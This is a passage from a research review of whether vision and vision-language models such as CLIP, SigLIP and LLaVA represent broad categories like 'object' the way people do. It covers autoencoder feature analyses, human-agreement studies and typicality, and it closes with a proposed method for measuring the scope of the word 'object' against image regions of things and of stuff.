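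The researchers trained autoencoders on ImageNet pictures. The table gives scores for CLIP's last layer, with averages from the paper's 2025 preprint:

| What they scored | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, same number of features | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka, same number of features | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Matryoshka, 4 times as many | 0.89 | 0.23 |
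| Matryoshka, 64 times as many | 1.00 | 0.13 |

When there were as many Matryoshka features as neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons. People's judgments tended to match the score. When shown the top 16 pictures for each of two features or neurons, they picked the higher-scoring set in 82.8% of 1,000 comparisons.

However, a true "object" feature would score low because the pictures that activate it should look different from one another. Suppose a feature fires at 1 on two photographs of teddy bears, which have a similarity of 0.8, and at 0.5 on a photograph of a gun, which has a similarity of 0.1 with each bear. Its score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2, or 0.45. If it fired at 1 on the gun too, it would be a better "object" feature, but its score would fall to 0.33.

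On ImageNet the penalty could be much worse. A feature that fired equally on every picture would score the average similarity of all pairs. That average is probably close to 0.01, because CLIP's last-layer neurons all have nearly the same score (0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002), which would happen if each neuron gave most pictures a similar weight. The score then couldn't distinguish a perfect "object" feature from a neuron that mixes cellphones with rulers. The human study can't correct for this, because participants were asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing", and they would choose three teddy bears over a mug, a gun and a teddy bear.

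### Features and an expert taxonomy

The preprint also compared features with the biological taxonomy of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The researchers gave a Matryoshka autoencoder nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the 16 pictures that activated it most and measured the depth of each pair's closest shared ancestor in the taxonomy. A depth of 2 means the pictures share a phylum, 3 a class and 4 an order.

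| Group of features | Average depth of shared ancestor | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 5 (latest) | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Later features are generally narrower, and Pach and colleagues suggest that the learned hierarchy can line up with the human one, but the match is loose. The first group breaks the order, although it has only three features, so one odd feature could be responsible. The pictures for each of its features also typically share a taxonomic class, whereas features for whole kingdoms would give depths closer to 1. This may be partly because the analysis uses only the 16 pictures that activate each feature most, and a feature for all animals could still respond most strongly to birds. The earliest and broadest groups have the lowest scores, as the teddy bear example predicts.

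### Features at several levels

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) nests features by how active they are for each picture, instead of having a fixed set of early features. The autoencoder has to rebuild CLIP's vector from the single most active feature, then from the top two, the top four and so on. A feature can therefore be among the first for one picture and rank much lower for another.

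Zaigrajew and colleagues' method rebuilds CLIP's vectors very accurately, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, while leaving about 80% of features inactive. In a dictionary of 6,144 features, that still means more than 1,000 are active at once, far too many to read as a list of concepts. The researchers matched features to words through CLIP's text encoder and verified more than 120 concepts. But a feature that helps to rebuild many images may not represent a broad category in a taxonomy. It could, for example, represent white backgrounds.

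#### INSIGHT

Patches are a better place to look for "object" because some show objects and others show sky or grass. *INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on about two billion patch vectors from a version of CLIP that smooths the vectors of similar patches. The autoencoder has 8,192 features in six nested groups, and about 12 are active per patch.

Wittenmayer and colleagues then worked out which features are parents of others from how often they fire together. For features j and k, they computed the share of j's total activation that falls on patches where k is also active, and they treated k as a parent of j if that share was at least 0.75. For example, if "jeep" fires at 2, 1 and 1 on three patches and "vehicle" is active on only the first two, the share is 3/4, so "vehicle" counts as a parent of "jeep". One of the resulting families has "motor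 car" at its centre.

The graph gives some indirect evidence about absorption in vision. Wherever it links two features, the broad one is active for at least three quarters of the narrow one's activation, so absorption between them is limited. But severe absorption would remove the link. If the "vehicle" feature were inactive on every jeep, for example, the graph would not connect it to the "jeep" feature, so we can't use the graph to estimate how common such cases are.

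The links also mix kinds with parts. "Leatherback turtle", a kind of turtle, and "turtle shell", a part of one, could both be children of "turtle". For "object", the links would not distinguish mugs from mug handles.

For each labelled region, the researchers measured the best overlap with any feature. On a dataset of object parts, this averaged 44.3%, against 32.2% for the best competing method. In a user study of about 900 features, participants rated a feature's pictures mostly or completely consistent more than half the time. They gave slightly lower ratings to features that fired often and found them harder to name. Wittenmayer and colleagues attribute this to the variety of pictures that general features cover.

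#### SAE++

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, argue that nesting has its own drawback. If an early feature captures something irrelevant, every larger dictionary has to include it too. They prove that such errors add up, though only for a simplified linear version. Their alternative trains one autoencoder on the model's vectors and a second on the first one's feature directions, to find "concepts of concepts". In one example, features for "truck" and "jeep" fall under "vehicle", and in another, "pinwheels" and "waterwheels" fall under "rotating structures".

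To score a group, Zhao and colleagues represent each narrow feature by the average picture that activates it, then average the similarity between the features in the group. SAE++ scored higher than the Matryoshka version in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On COCO pictures with the text-answering model Qwen3-VL, SAE++ scored 0.98 and the Matryoshka version 0.46. Ordinary clustering of the first autoencoder's features came closer, scoring 0.70 on ImageNet to SAE++'s 0.78, so simple methods can find much of the grouping.

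This score has the same bias as the monosemanticity score. A group for "object" that contained features for mugs, guns and teddy bears would score lower than a group with features for three kinds of truck. The median group scored 1.00 on both ImageNet and COCO with Qwen3-VL, so its features respond, on average, to nearly identical pictures. Many groups may therefore contain near-copies of one concept and be much narrower than "vehicle".

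Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the groups affect what the model writes. They chose ten groups at random and 100 COCO images for each, and raised or lowered every feature in each group. Four language models then judged whether the group's concept had appeared in the output or disappeared from it.

| What the researchers changed | Concept inserted | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0.0% |
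| Random features | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matching Matryoshka group | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single SAE++ feature | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Changing the whole group of features had more effect than changing its most effective feature alone, as expected if the features share a broader concept. Some of the difference may come simply from changing more features at once. The example Zhao and colleagues describe in detail is "table", which is closer to the basic level than to a broad word like "furniture".

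### Border collies and other labelling errors

An autoencoder produces numbered features that someone has to name. The LessWrong post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* describes two opposite mistakes: labeling a feature for all dogs "Border Collie", and labeling a feature for border collies "dog". The first is easy to make if the images that activate the feature most strongly all happen to show border collies.

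The post proposes having a language model write increasingly specific descriptions, from any dog to a border collie turning its head towards the sunset. An image generator would then draw them, and the researcher would check at which level the feature stops firing. A feature for dogs should fire on a poodle, while a feature for border collies shouldn't. For "object", the series would have to run from mugs through containers to unrelated items, with sky and grass as negative examples.

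The check depends on what the generator draws. In the post's example, a feature for ships, the generator drew pictures unlike those the model had learned from. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin found that generators given a broad word can also draw the same kind of thing every time, so a prompt for "any dog at all" might produce only labradors. Listing the breeds would be safer.

A label can misdescribe what a feature responds to, as well as how broad it is. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or mainly to a local texture such as fur. A fur detector would also respond to a teddy bear, which could make it look broader than it is.

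A common way to name features automatically is to give each one the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the feature's direction. This works poorly for the later features of a Matryoshka autoencoder because they hold only what the broader features leave out. In one of Wittenmayer and colleagues' examples, a feature for baked potatoes matched "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, until they added the vector of its parent feature, "potatoes", to its own. Broad features avoid this problem, but a real "object" feature could still get another name if CLIP's text vector for "object" is badly placed.

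The word "object" and pictures of objects may not share a feature. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on both text and image vectors from four models. Nearly all the heavily used features fired almost only for text or almost only for images, though their directions were often largely unrelated to the difference between text and image vectors. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each input, so a small difference between text and images can be enough to stop a feature from firing for one of them. Someone who found the feature that fires for the word "object" would therefore still have to look for its counterpart in pictures.

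They also retrained the autoencoders from different random starting points. The dictionaries as a whole matched poorly, with a similarity of 0.16, but the 512 most used features matched at 0.92. This result is more encouraging because a broad feature should fire often, so if one exists, it is more likely than a narrow one to reappear after retraining.

### Has anyone tested a feature for "object"?

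A feature can fire on the right pictures without influencing the model's answers. To test for influence, Pach and colleagues changed single features in CLIP's image encoder and read the answers of LLaVA, which receives the encoder's output. When they raised a "pencil" feature, LLaVA's love poem became a poem about pencils. When they lowered a "knife" feature, LLaVA left the knives out of its description of a cutting board. Across 100 features, raising a feature made its concept appear in 48.7% of answers.

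A feature's effect can also be broader than the pictures that activate it. For example, a feature that activates on pictures of golden retrievers could trigger output about any dog, perhaps because LLaVA's language model doesn't distinguish breeds as finely as the image encoder does.

Pencils, knives and tables each have a recognisable look, so results for them are weak evidence that models have a feature for "object". A convincing feature for "object" would have to fire on mugs, guns and teddy bears but not on sky, and switching it off would have to affect whether the model calls a mug an object, but not whether it calls it a mug. The experiments by Pach and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues come closest to such a test, but they don't establish that any model has a separate feature for "object".

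## Do models draw broad categories where people do?

A model could have a clear internal feature for "weapon" and still place the category's boundary where most people wouldn't. Checking this requires data on how people group things, and the odd-one-out task is a common way to collect it. A participant looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the gun from a teddy bear, a gun and a mug saw the bear and the mug as more alike than either was to the gun, perhaps because neither is dangerous. There is no single correct answer, and someone else might pick the teddy bear because the other two are hard.

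A vision model can do the odd-one-out task without any words. Researchers compute the dot product (the sum of entry-by-entry products) for each pair of picture vectors, keep the pair with the highest value, and take the remaining picture as the odd one out. If the values are 0.5 for bear and mug, 0.4 for mug and gun, and 0.2 for bear and gun, the gun is narrowly the odd one out. Taking the exponential of each value and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials gives the gun a 38% probability of being the odd one out, the bear 34% and the mug 28%.

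### Agreement at three levels

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected choices from 473 people about triplets of ImageNet photographs. Coarse triplets show three different categories, like the bear, the gun and the mug. Fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point when its choice matches the majority's. Random guessing would score 33%.

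The study's preprint, which has the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), lists scores for each model. The "after" columns give scores after training with AligNet, the researchers' method. The last row shows how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

| Model | Coarse | After | Fine | After | Boundary | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 60.0% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
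| SigLIP, base size | 46.9% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| DINOv2, base size | 57.4% | 68.6% | 57.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | – | 61.3% | – | 89.9% | – |
| One participant | 61.9% | – | 65.9% | – | 89.2% | – |

Before the extra training, ViT-B was close to the human level on class boundaries but barely better than chance on coarse triplets. SigLIP also fell furthest short of the human level on coarse triplets, by 15 points, compared with 12 on fine triplets and 7 on class boundaries. DINOv2, however, fell further short on fine triplets than on coarse ones.

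One reason models' broad categories differ from people's is that models group pictures by superficial features. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. Similarly, lizards were close to some plants and fruits in ViT-B's representations.

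Muttenthaler and colleagues call Gemini, a text-answering model, especially weak on coarse triplets because the AligNet models did better. But Gemini's 61.3% is almost the same as the rate at which one person agreed with the others, so this comparison gives little reason to think its broad groupings are unusual. Language may help models match people's judgments. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) found that text-answering models' similarity ratings for 30 types of rock tracked people's most closely, followed by CLIP's image encoders and then classifiers trained on images alone.

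### Transferring human judgements

AligNet starts from THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 pictures of objects. That is too few pictures for retraining a large model, so the researchers first built a "teacher". They froze a large SigLIP model and learned only a linear adjustment to its vectors,

x′ = Wx + b,

with a penalty that keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that pictures mostly keep their nearest neighbours. The adjustment is fitted to estimated probabilities of human choices, which include how divided people were. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%.

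The researchers then used the teacher to sort ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each. Finally, they trained other models, the "students", to minimise

KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the student's original set of weights and θ the new one. The second term discourages the student from losing what it had already learned.

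On coarse triplets, every student model predicted the majority's choice at least 65.7% of the time, more often than a single participant did. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Its correlation with human response times on these triplets rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The students also got better at learning a category from one labelled picture in 32 of 40 tests.

For the base-sized SigLIP, the linear adjustment alone raised the coarse score from 46.9% to 68.2%, nearly matching the full method's score. SigLIP's vectors must already have contained most of the broad distinctions that people make, but ordinary similarity gave them too little weight. The same adjustment raised ViT-B only to 41.0%. Training ViT-B to copy an unadjusted SigLIP teacher, with no human data, raised it to 56.2%, so much of its improvement came from SigLIP rather than from human judgements.

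The odd-one-out task uses no words, so none of this shows that the word "weapon" covers the right pictures. Like other tests on ImageNet, the task also can't show where "object" stops applying. On a separate set of similarity ratings, the preprint reports no apparent difference between the methods within fruits, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that this is because THINGS contains more animals and cars. Models also often have no single human answer to match, since a participant agreed with the others on only 62% of coarse triplets.

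### Do models prefer basic-level names?

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether two open models that answer in text share people's preference for basic-level names such as "dog". They showed the models 50 photographs from each of the 565 categories in the Ecoset dataset, with the prompt "Describe the main subject in this image in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained Ecoset's name for the category.

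| Pictures and prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | Molmo 7B-D |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 60% | 52% |
| Living things | 64% | 55% |
| Non-living things | 58% | 51% |
| All pictures, expert prompt | 54% | 49% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do. They require a rate of at least 50% to call it a preference, but with three levels to choose from, the most common one could have a much smaller share. They also didn't examine the misses. The answers "jet", "vehicle" and "bird" would all count as misses for a picture labelled "airplane", so the true share of basic-level names could be well above 60%.

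The difference between living and non-living things matches a pattern in people, who use narrow names more often for non-living things. But calculated from the paper's counts, the difference is only about 4 points for Llama and 3 for Molmo. Since all 50 pictures in a category share one expected word, a few categories with awkward names could produce a gap of that size.

The expert prompt told the model to name the relevant kind of expert, say that it was one, and then describe the subject. With this prompt, the model used basic-level names less often, as human experts do. However, answers under both prompts were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the expert introduction used some of them, so some answers may have ended before the name.

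A more basic objection is that the models may have copied the habits of people who write captions. A model could use "dog" because its training text did, whereas Rosch and colleagues traced the human preference for such words to the attributes that dogs share. Ecoset's creators chose its categories partly by how often people use the words, so a model that favours common words would do well. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the result.

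Some evidence suggests that how specific a model's answers are is partly a habit. The expert prompt changed the names the model gave without changing its weights, and SpeciaRL's training on bird photographs sharply reduced generic answers about cars and aircraft. But people also change their wording to suit the occasion, so flexible naming doesn't rule out a basic level in the representations. Class-boundary triplets don't settle this, because their two matching pictures come from the same narrow class, and recognising that two beagles belong together isn't evidence for a special category "dog".

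### Is a chair better furniture than a lamp?

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) recounts that people rate chairs and sofas as more typical furniture than clocks and vases. A model could count all the same things as furniture that people do and still rank their typicality very differently.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models, including CLIP's text encoders, on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. Clusters of the models' word vectors matched the human categories well above chance, but for most models the correlation with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category was below 0.2. That figure comes from the models' input vectors, before any processing in context, so it may understate what later layers represent.

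*How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) included pictures. People listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds, and an item's typicality was the share of people who listed it. The table shows the rank correlation between typicality and each of three kinds of CLIP similarity, averaged over 27 categories.

| What CLIP compared | Correlation with people |
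|---|---|
| Member's name and category's name | 0.41 |
| Member's pictures and the category's average picture | 0.27 |
| Member's pictures and category's name | 0.10 |

The last row, the most relevant to a word's scope, is by far the weakest. A high score between a picture of a chair and the word "furniture" is a very poor guide to whether people consider chairs typical furniture. Vemuri and colleagues suggest that there may be a "fundamentally nonhuman conceptual gap" between CLIP's representations of images and text. Part of the difference may come from the human data, since people list common words quickly, and a text encoder is more likely to reflect how common a word is.

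A perfect correlation with typicality isn't a realistic target. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) built vectors from people's own odd-one-out choices, and even these had a median correlation with typicality of only 0.55 across nine categories (0.69 for weapons and 0.43 for furniture). CLIP's text-only result is not far below that median, but its picture-to-word result is far below it. Newer models also seem to have trouble comparing images with text. *Aligned Machine* (2026) reports that multimodal embedding models agreed with people on 59–64% of comparisons between images and 52–56% of those between images and text. Agreement was lowest for comparisons between texts, however, whereas CLIP does better with text alone than when matching pictures to words.

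Models can also exaggerate typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a member of various categories. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer made up 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of people's. Among people, 14% named orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange. The procedures for people and models differed, so the comparison is rough.

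### Differences between languages and groups

People also differ in which items they rank as typical of a category, which complicates comparing models with a single human standard. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues compared data from native speakers of five languages. Averaged over eight categories, the correlation was 0.71 between English and French speakers but as low as 0.25 for another pair. The median correlation was 0.77 for vehicles and 0.15 for vegetables. Some of these comparisons used only six items, and the Portuguese data came from children.

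GPT-4o-mini rated the items from text alone. Its ratings correlated most strongly with those of French speakers (0.74), followed by speakers of English (0.69), German (0.46), Spanish (0.44) and Portuguese (0.17). The amount of training text in each language can't fully explain this order, because French probably makes up only about 3% of the text.

Rankings also vary among English speakers. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.86 between younger and older adults' rankings. The younger adults' rankings correlated less with Rosch's 1975 ratings, at 0.66 overall and 0.33 for vegetables. A model compared with Rosch's ratings could therefore seem to differ from people in general when it differs only from American students of fifty years ago.

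These studies concern which members of a category are typical. There is less evidence on where different languages draw the boundaries of broad categories. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) describes how often captions in different languages use grouping words such as "furniture" as an open question. Its method translates the captions into English, finds the nouns, and traces them up the WordNet hierarchy to seven broad categories. Translation could hide some differences between languages, because it replaces a word that has no English equivalent with the nearest English one.

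A model's answers may also vary between languages for reasons unrelated to how speakers use the words. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found more than 20 common colour terms in models' answers in English and Chinese but fewer than 10 in most other languages, and attributed the difference to training data. The same could happen with broad words for objects.

### Whose categories should be the standard?

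One position is that human categories are the right standard because people give the instructions. A parent who tells a robot to put the toys away means whatever the parent considers a toy. If the robot leaves a doll on the stairs, it has made a mistake, however coherent its own category is. Lampinen and Greff also present human-like organisation as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems, and point to AligNet's better performance on ordinary vision tasks. But those tests mostly use labels people chose, so one would expect human-like groupings to help.

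The other position is that researchers should first describe a model's own categories without assuming they match ours. An agreement score of 47% shows that SigLIP groups pictures differently from people, but not how. Sawyer and colleagues counted expected words, which can't reveal a category that has no English name. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves write that human judgement is "full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies", and that perfect agreement may not always be desirable.

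Shani and colleagues' results could support this second position. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to its category's centre),

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is. Lower is better, and human categories score worse than the models' clusters. But the distances are measured in the model's own space, and the method that produced the clusters looks for groups that are tight in that space, so the human categories start at a disadvantage. Shani and colleagues don't consider the human categories defective either. They suggest that the apparent inefficiency may make human concepts more flexible.

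The first position is more convincing about what counts as an error when a word appears in an instruction, provided that someone specifies which people and what purpose the standard reflects. The second is more useful for finding out why the error happened. If a model leaves crossbows out of "weapon", it may be grouping them with musical instruments because of their shape, or with trees because of the backgrounds in its training pictures. These faults need different fixes, but both could produce the same agreement score.

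## How can the scope of "object" be measured in a given model?

The scope of "object" can be measured by scoring the word against many image regions, including some that clearly aren't objects. No published study appears to have run this exact test. The closest is *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025), which tested whether CLIP could identify the colour of "the object" or "the background" in pictures with coloured and grey parts. For "the object", CLIP chose the right colour 73% to 92% of the time in three of the four combinations of coloured and grey parts. When the object was grey and the background coloured, it was right only 0.19% of the time, because it gave the background's colour. CLIP seems to connect the two words with different parts of a picture, but a strong colour can override the connection. The test doesn't show which kinds of things CLIP counts as objects.

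The procedure below is for a contrastive model, which gives a similarity score directly. Models that answer in text need a few changes.

### Choose regions that include sky and grass

The test can use photographs in which people have outlined both things and stuff, such as those in the COCO-Stuff dataset. The stuff provides regions that the word should exclude. Twenty categories of things and five of stuff, with 50 regions in each, would be a reasonable start. With 50 regions, a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of 30 points between mugs and guns would be clear, but a gap of 5 wouldn't.

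COCO's categories don't include guns, so pictures of guns have to come from another source. If the guns appear in catalogue photographs and the mugs in messy kitchens, a difference in scores might only reflect the style of photograph. Where possible, the things and the stuff should come from the same pictures.

The regions also need to be matched for size, because sky often fills half a photograph, while a mug may fill a hundredth of it. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026), a study of how models that answer in text locate objects, excluded anything that filled less than 0.4% or more than 60% of the image, according to its supplement. A simple way to match sizes more closely is to lay the mug's mask over part of the sky, which gives a sky region of the same size and shape.

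Position in the image also affects the measurement. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of a picture to the edge removed "dog" from the concepts with the highest weights in CLIP's image vector. Things tend to be near the centre of photographs and sky near the top, so a fair comparison uses regions at similar distances from the centre.

The categories need checking because taxonomies don't always follow ordinary speech. WordNet puts people and dogs under "object", though few speakers would call a person an object. Words can also match the wrong entry in a taxonomy. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) linked German keywords to a thesaurus of art and architecture, and "Schiff" matched both "ship" and "nave", the central part of a church. The remedy is to have several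 people look at each region and answer "Is this an object?" The main test should use the clear cases, and trees, windows, puddles and other disputed cases should be reported separately.

### Score each region

Comparing the word "object" with each region of an image requires a separate vector for each region. *In Defense of Lazy Visual Grounding for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) averages the image features inside a region's mask and computes the cosine similarity between that average and each text vector. It uses SCLIP, a version of CLIP with altered self-attention, because ordinary CLIP trains only its whole-image vector to match text.

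Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, offer an alternative that keeps the whole-image vector. They run CLIP's 24-layer image encoder normally up to layer 22, then let the whole-image vector draw only on patches from the chosen region. This made CLIP considerably better at identifying parts of animals, though it remained far behind LLaVA. Running both methods is an easy way to check whether a result depends on how one builds the region's vector.

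Patches on the edge of a mask contain both the object and its surroundings. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count any patch that overlaps the mask by at least one pixel. A stricter rule would include less background, but it might discard useful information. When they replaced every patch touching an object with an average vector, LLaVA-1.5-7B's recognition rate fell from 58.1% to 19.4%, but it fell only to 55.3% when they left the outermost of these patches unchanged. The edge patches seem to have been enough for recognition, so it is worth scoring each region under both rules.

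One way to represent the text is to put "object", "thing" and "item" into several templates, such as "a photo of an object" and "there is an object in the picture", and average the template vectors for each word. It is better to keep the three words separate, since the detectors tested earlier gave quite different results for "objects" and "entities". Volkov and colleagues found that averaging templates gave higher ImageNet accuracy with SigLIP 2 than any single template.

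A badly chosen template can ruin the test by making a model seem unable to recognise things that it can. For the model in *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026), average accuracy on three datasets of food, birds and flowers was 3.26% with templates such as "bird pics : {}." and 42.11% with ordinary photo templates.

Finally, subtract each region's average similarity to unrelated words:

s(r, w) = cos(r, w) − (1/m) Σ cos(r, u), summing over m unrelated words u.

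Here r is the region's vector and w is the vector for the word being tested. Some regions score high with almost any text, and the subtraction removes that advantage. The unrelated words should not name anything visible, for example "Tuesday", "grammar" and "inflation". If the list included "mug", it would lower the scores of mugs in particular. LERF's relevancy score makes a similar correction, but one of its baselines is "object", so it can't be used to test that word.

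### Separation, acceptance and consistency

Three quantities describe the word's scope:

- Separation is the chance that a random thing scores higher than a random patch of stuff. It equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
- The acceptance rate is the share of a category's regions that score above a cut-off, calculated for each category.
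- Consistency is the share of regions accepted under a narrow word that the model also accepts under a broader one. A region accepted as "gun" should be accepted as "weapon" and "object" too.

Here is an invented example with one region per category. For simplicity, it assumes that all five regions have the same average similarity to the unrelated words. The subtraction would then lower every score equally, so the table omits it.

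| Region | "object" | "weapon" | "gun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Mug | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gun | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Sky | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Grass | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Pairing each of the three things with each of the two kinds of stuff gives six pairs. The teddy bear and the mug both score higher than the sky and the grass, and the gun scores higher than the sky but lower than the grass. The thing scores higher in five of the six pairs, so separation is 5/6, or 0.83.

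With a cut-off of 0.24, the label "object" applies to the teddy bear and the mug but not to the gun. Lowering the cut-off to 0.21 would include the gun but also the grass, so no cut-off gives the right scope. The model is also inconsistent, because at 0.24 it labels the gun a "gun" and a "weapon" but not an "object".

The subtraction could change this result. Suppose the gun's average similarity to the unrelated words is 0.14, while every other region's is 0.17. The gun's corrected score for "object" is then 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the grass, and separation rises to 1. In that case, the gun's raw score would have been low because its region has low similarity to text in general.

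A high average separation can hide a missing category. If a model separated 19 categories of things perfectly from stuff but was at chance on guns, its average would still be 0.975. Studies should therefore report separation for each category as well as the average. In the invented example, separation is 1 for the teddy bear, 1 for the mug and 0.5 for the gun.

The cut-off should be chosen on a separate set of photographs, since choosing it on the test set would inflate the results. One sensible rule is to set it for each word so that the model wrongly accepts 5% of the regions the word doesn't cover. For "object" those regions are stuff, such as sky and grass, while for "weapon" they also include mugs and teddy bears. A model that accepts everything has perfect consistency, so consistency has to be reported together with the rate of wrong acceptances.

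Regions from the same photograph share lighting and context, so they aren't independent. Resampling whole photographs and recalculating the three measures each time gives an estimate of their uncertainty.

### Other reasons for a high or low score

**The gap between image and text vectors.** *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes competing explanations for this "modality gap", including one that traces it to the random starting weights and another that rejects that cause. It is tempting to close the gap before measuring anything, but this can do harm. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, define the gap g as the average image vector minus the average text vector. A standard correction subtracts αg from each image vector x and adds αg to each text vector t, which makes their score

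x·t + α(x·g) − α(g·t) − α²‖g‖².

The third term differs from word to word, so the correction favours some words over others. On ten image-classification datasets, too strong a correction turned 33,804 correct answers into wrong ones. On average, 67.2% of these new errors on each dataset went to five categories.

The formula also suggests that the procedure for "object" doesn't need this correction. The term α(x·g) is the same for every word, so subtracting a region's average similarity to unrelated words removes it. The rest of the correction is the same for every region, so it doesn't change separation, and choosing a separate cut-off for each word accounts for it. This holds exactly only if one doesn't rescale the shifted vectors to length 1.

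The vector for a patch of sky may contain information about the aeroplane beside it. Ro and colleagues describe a small number of patches with unusually long vectors, which tend to lie in plain background areas and hold information about the whole image. These patches are a particular problem here because sky and grass serve as the comparison. The remedy is to leave out patches whose vectors exceed a length limit, which Ro and colleagues set at 60 for one size of CLIP and 100 for the others.

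Their method of cutting two crops from a picture, one patch apart, provides a further check, because most of the content is identical but its position and surroundings change slightly. In the smaller CLIP, attention to the long-vector patches moved about twice as far between crops as attention to the rest. If a sky region's score changes much between crops, the score probably depends on something outside that region.

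Removing the neighbouring object is a more direct test. Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased objects from photographs and filled the gaps with realistic background. One could erase the aeroplane in the same way and score the sky again. If the sky's score for "object" drops, the aeroplane was contributing to it.

Blocking attention between a region and its surroundings also works, but in a text-answering model the block has to cover both the image encoder and the language model. When Takishita and colleagues blocked attention only in the encoder, LLaVA's language model recovered much of the missing context. In the 13-billion-parameter version, blocking attention in the encoder's last six layers had almost no effect on the model's ability to identify parts of animals.

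Studies disagree about how word frequency affects CLIP's scores. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that more frequent words get higher scores, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that rarer visual descriptions do. Rare descriptions may score higher because they tend to be more specific. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that concrete words contribute more to CLIP's matching than abstract ones, and that frequency doesn't explain the difference.

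Raising or lowering all of a word's scores equally would leave separation unchanged. But frequency could also change what a word's vector points to, as the theory of caption training implies. One way to check is to run the whole test on a few other broad words that are about as common in captions as "object", such as "device" or "container" if their counts are similar. If they all miss guns, the problem is less likely to be specific to "object".

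### Changes for models that answer in text

A model that answers in text has to be asked about a marked region, for example "Is the item in the red box an object?" Its score can be the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word. Many models say "yes" too readily. In tests reported in the supplement by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, models wrongly answered "yes" to 56% to 70% of questions about things missing from the picture. Asking them to list what was present, choosing from a fixed set of names, reduced the false positive rate to between 27% and 45%.

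For "object", an alternative to yes-or-no questions is to have the model choose between "an object" and "part of the background", with the order of the options varied. A general tendency to answer "yes" affects separation less than acceptance, because it raises the scores of mugs and sky alike.

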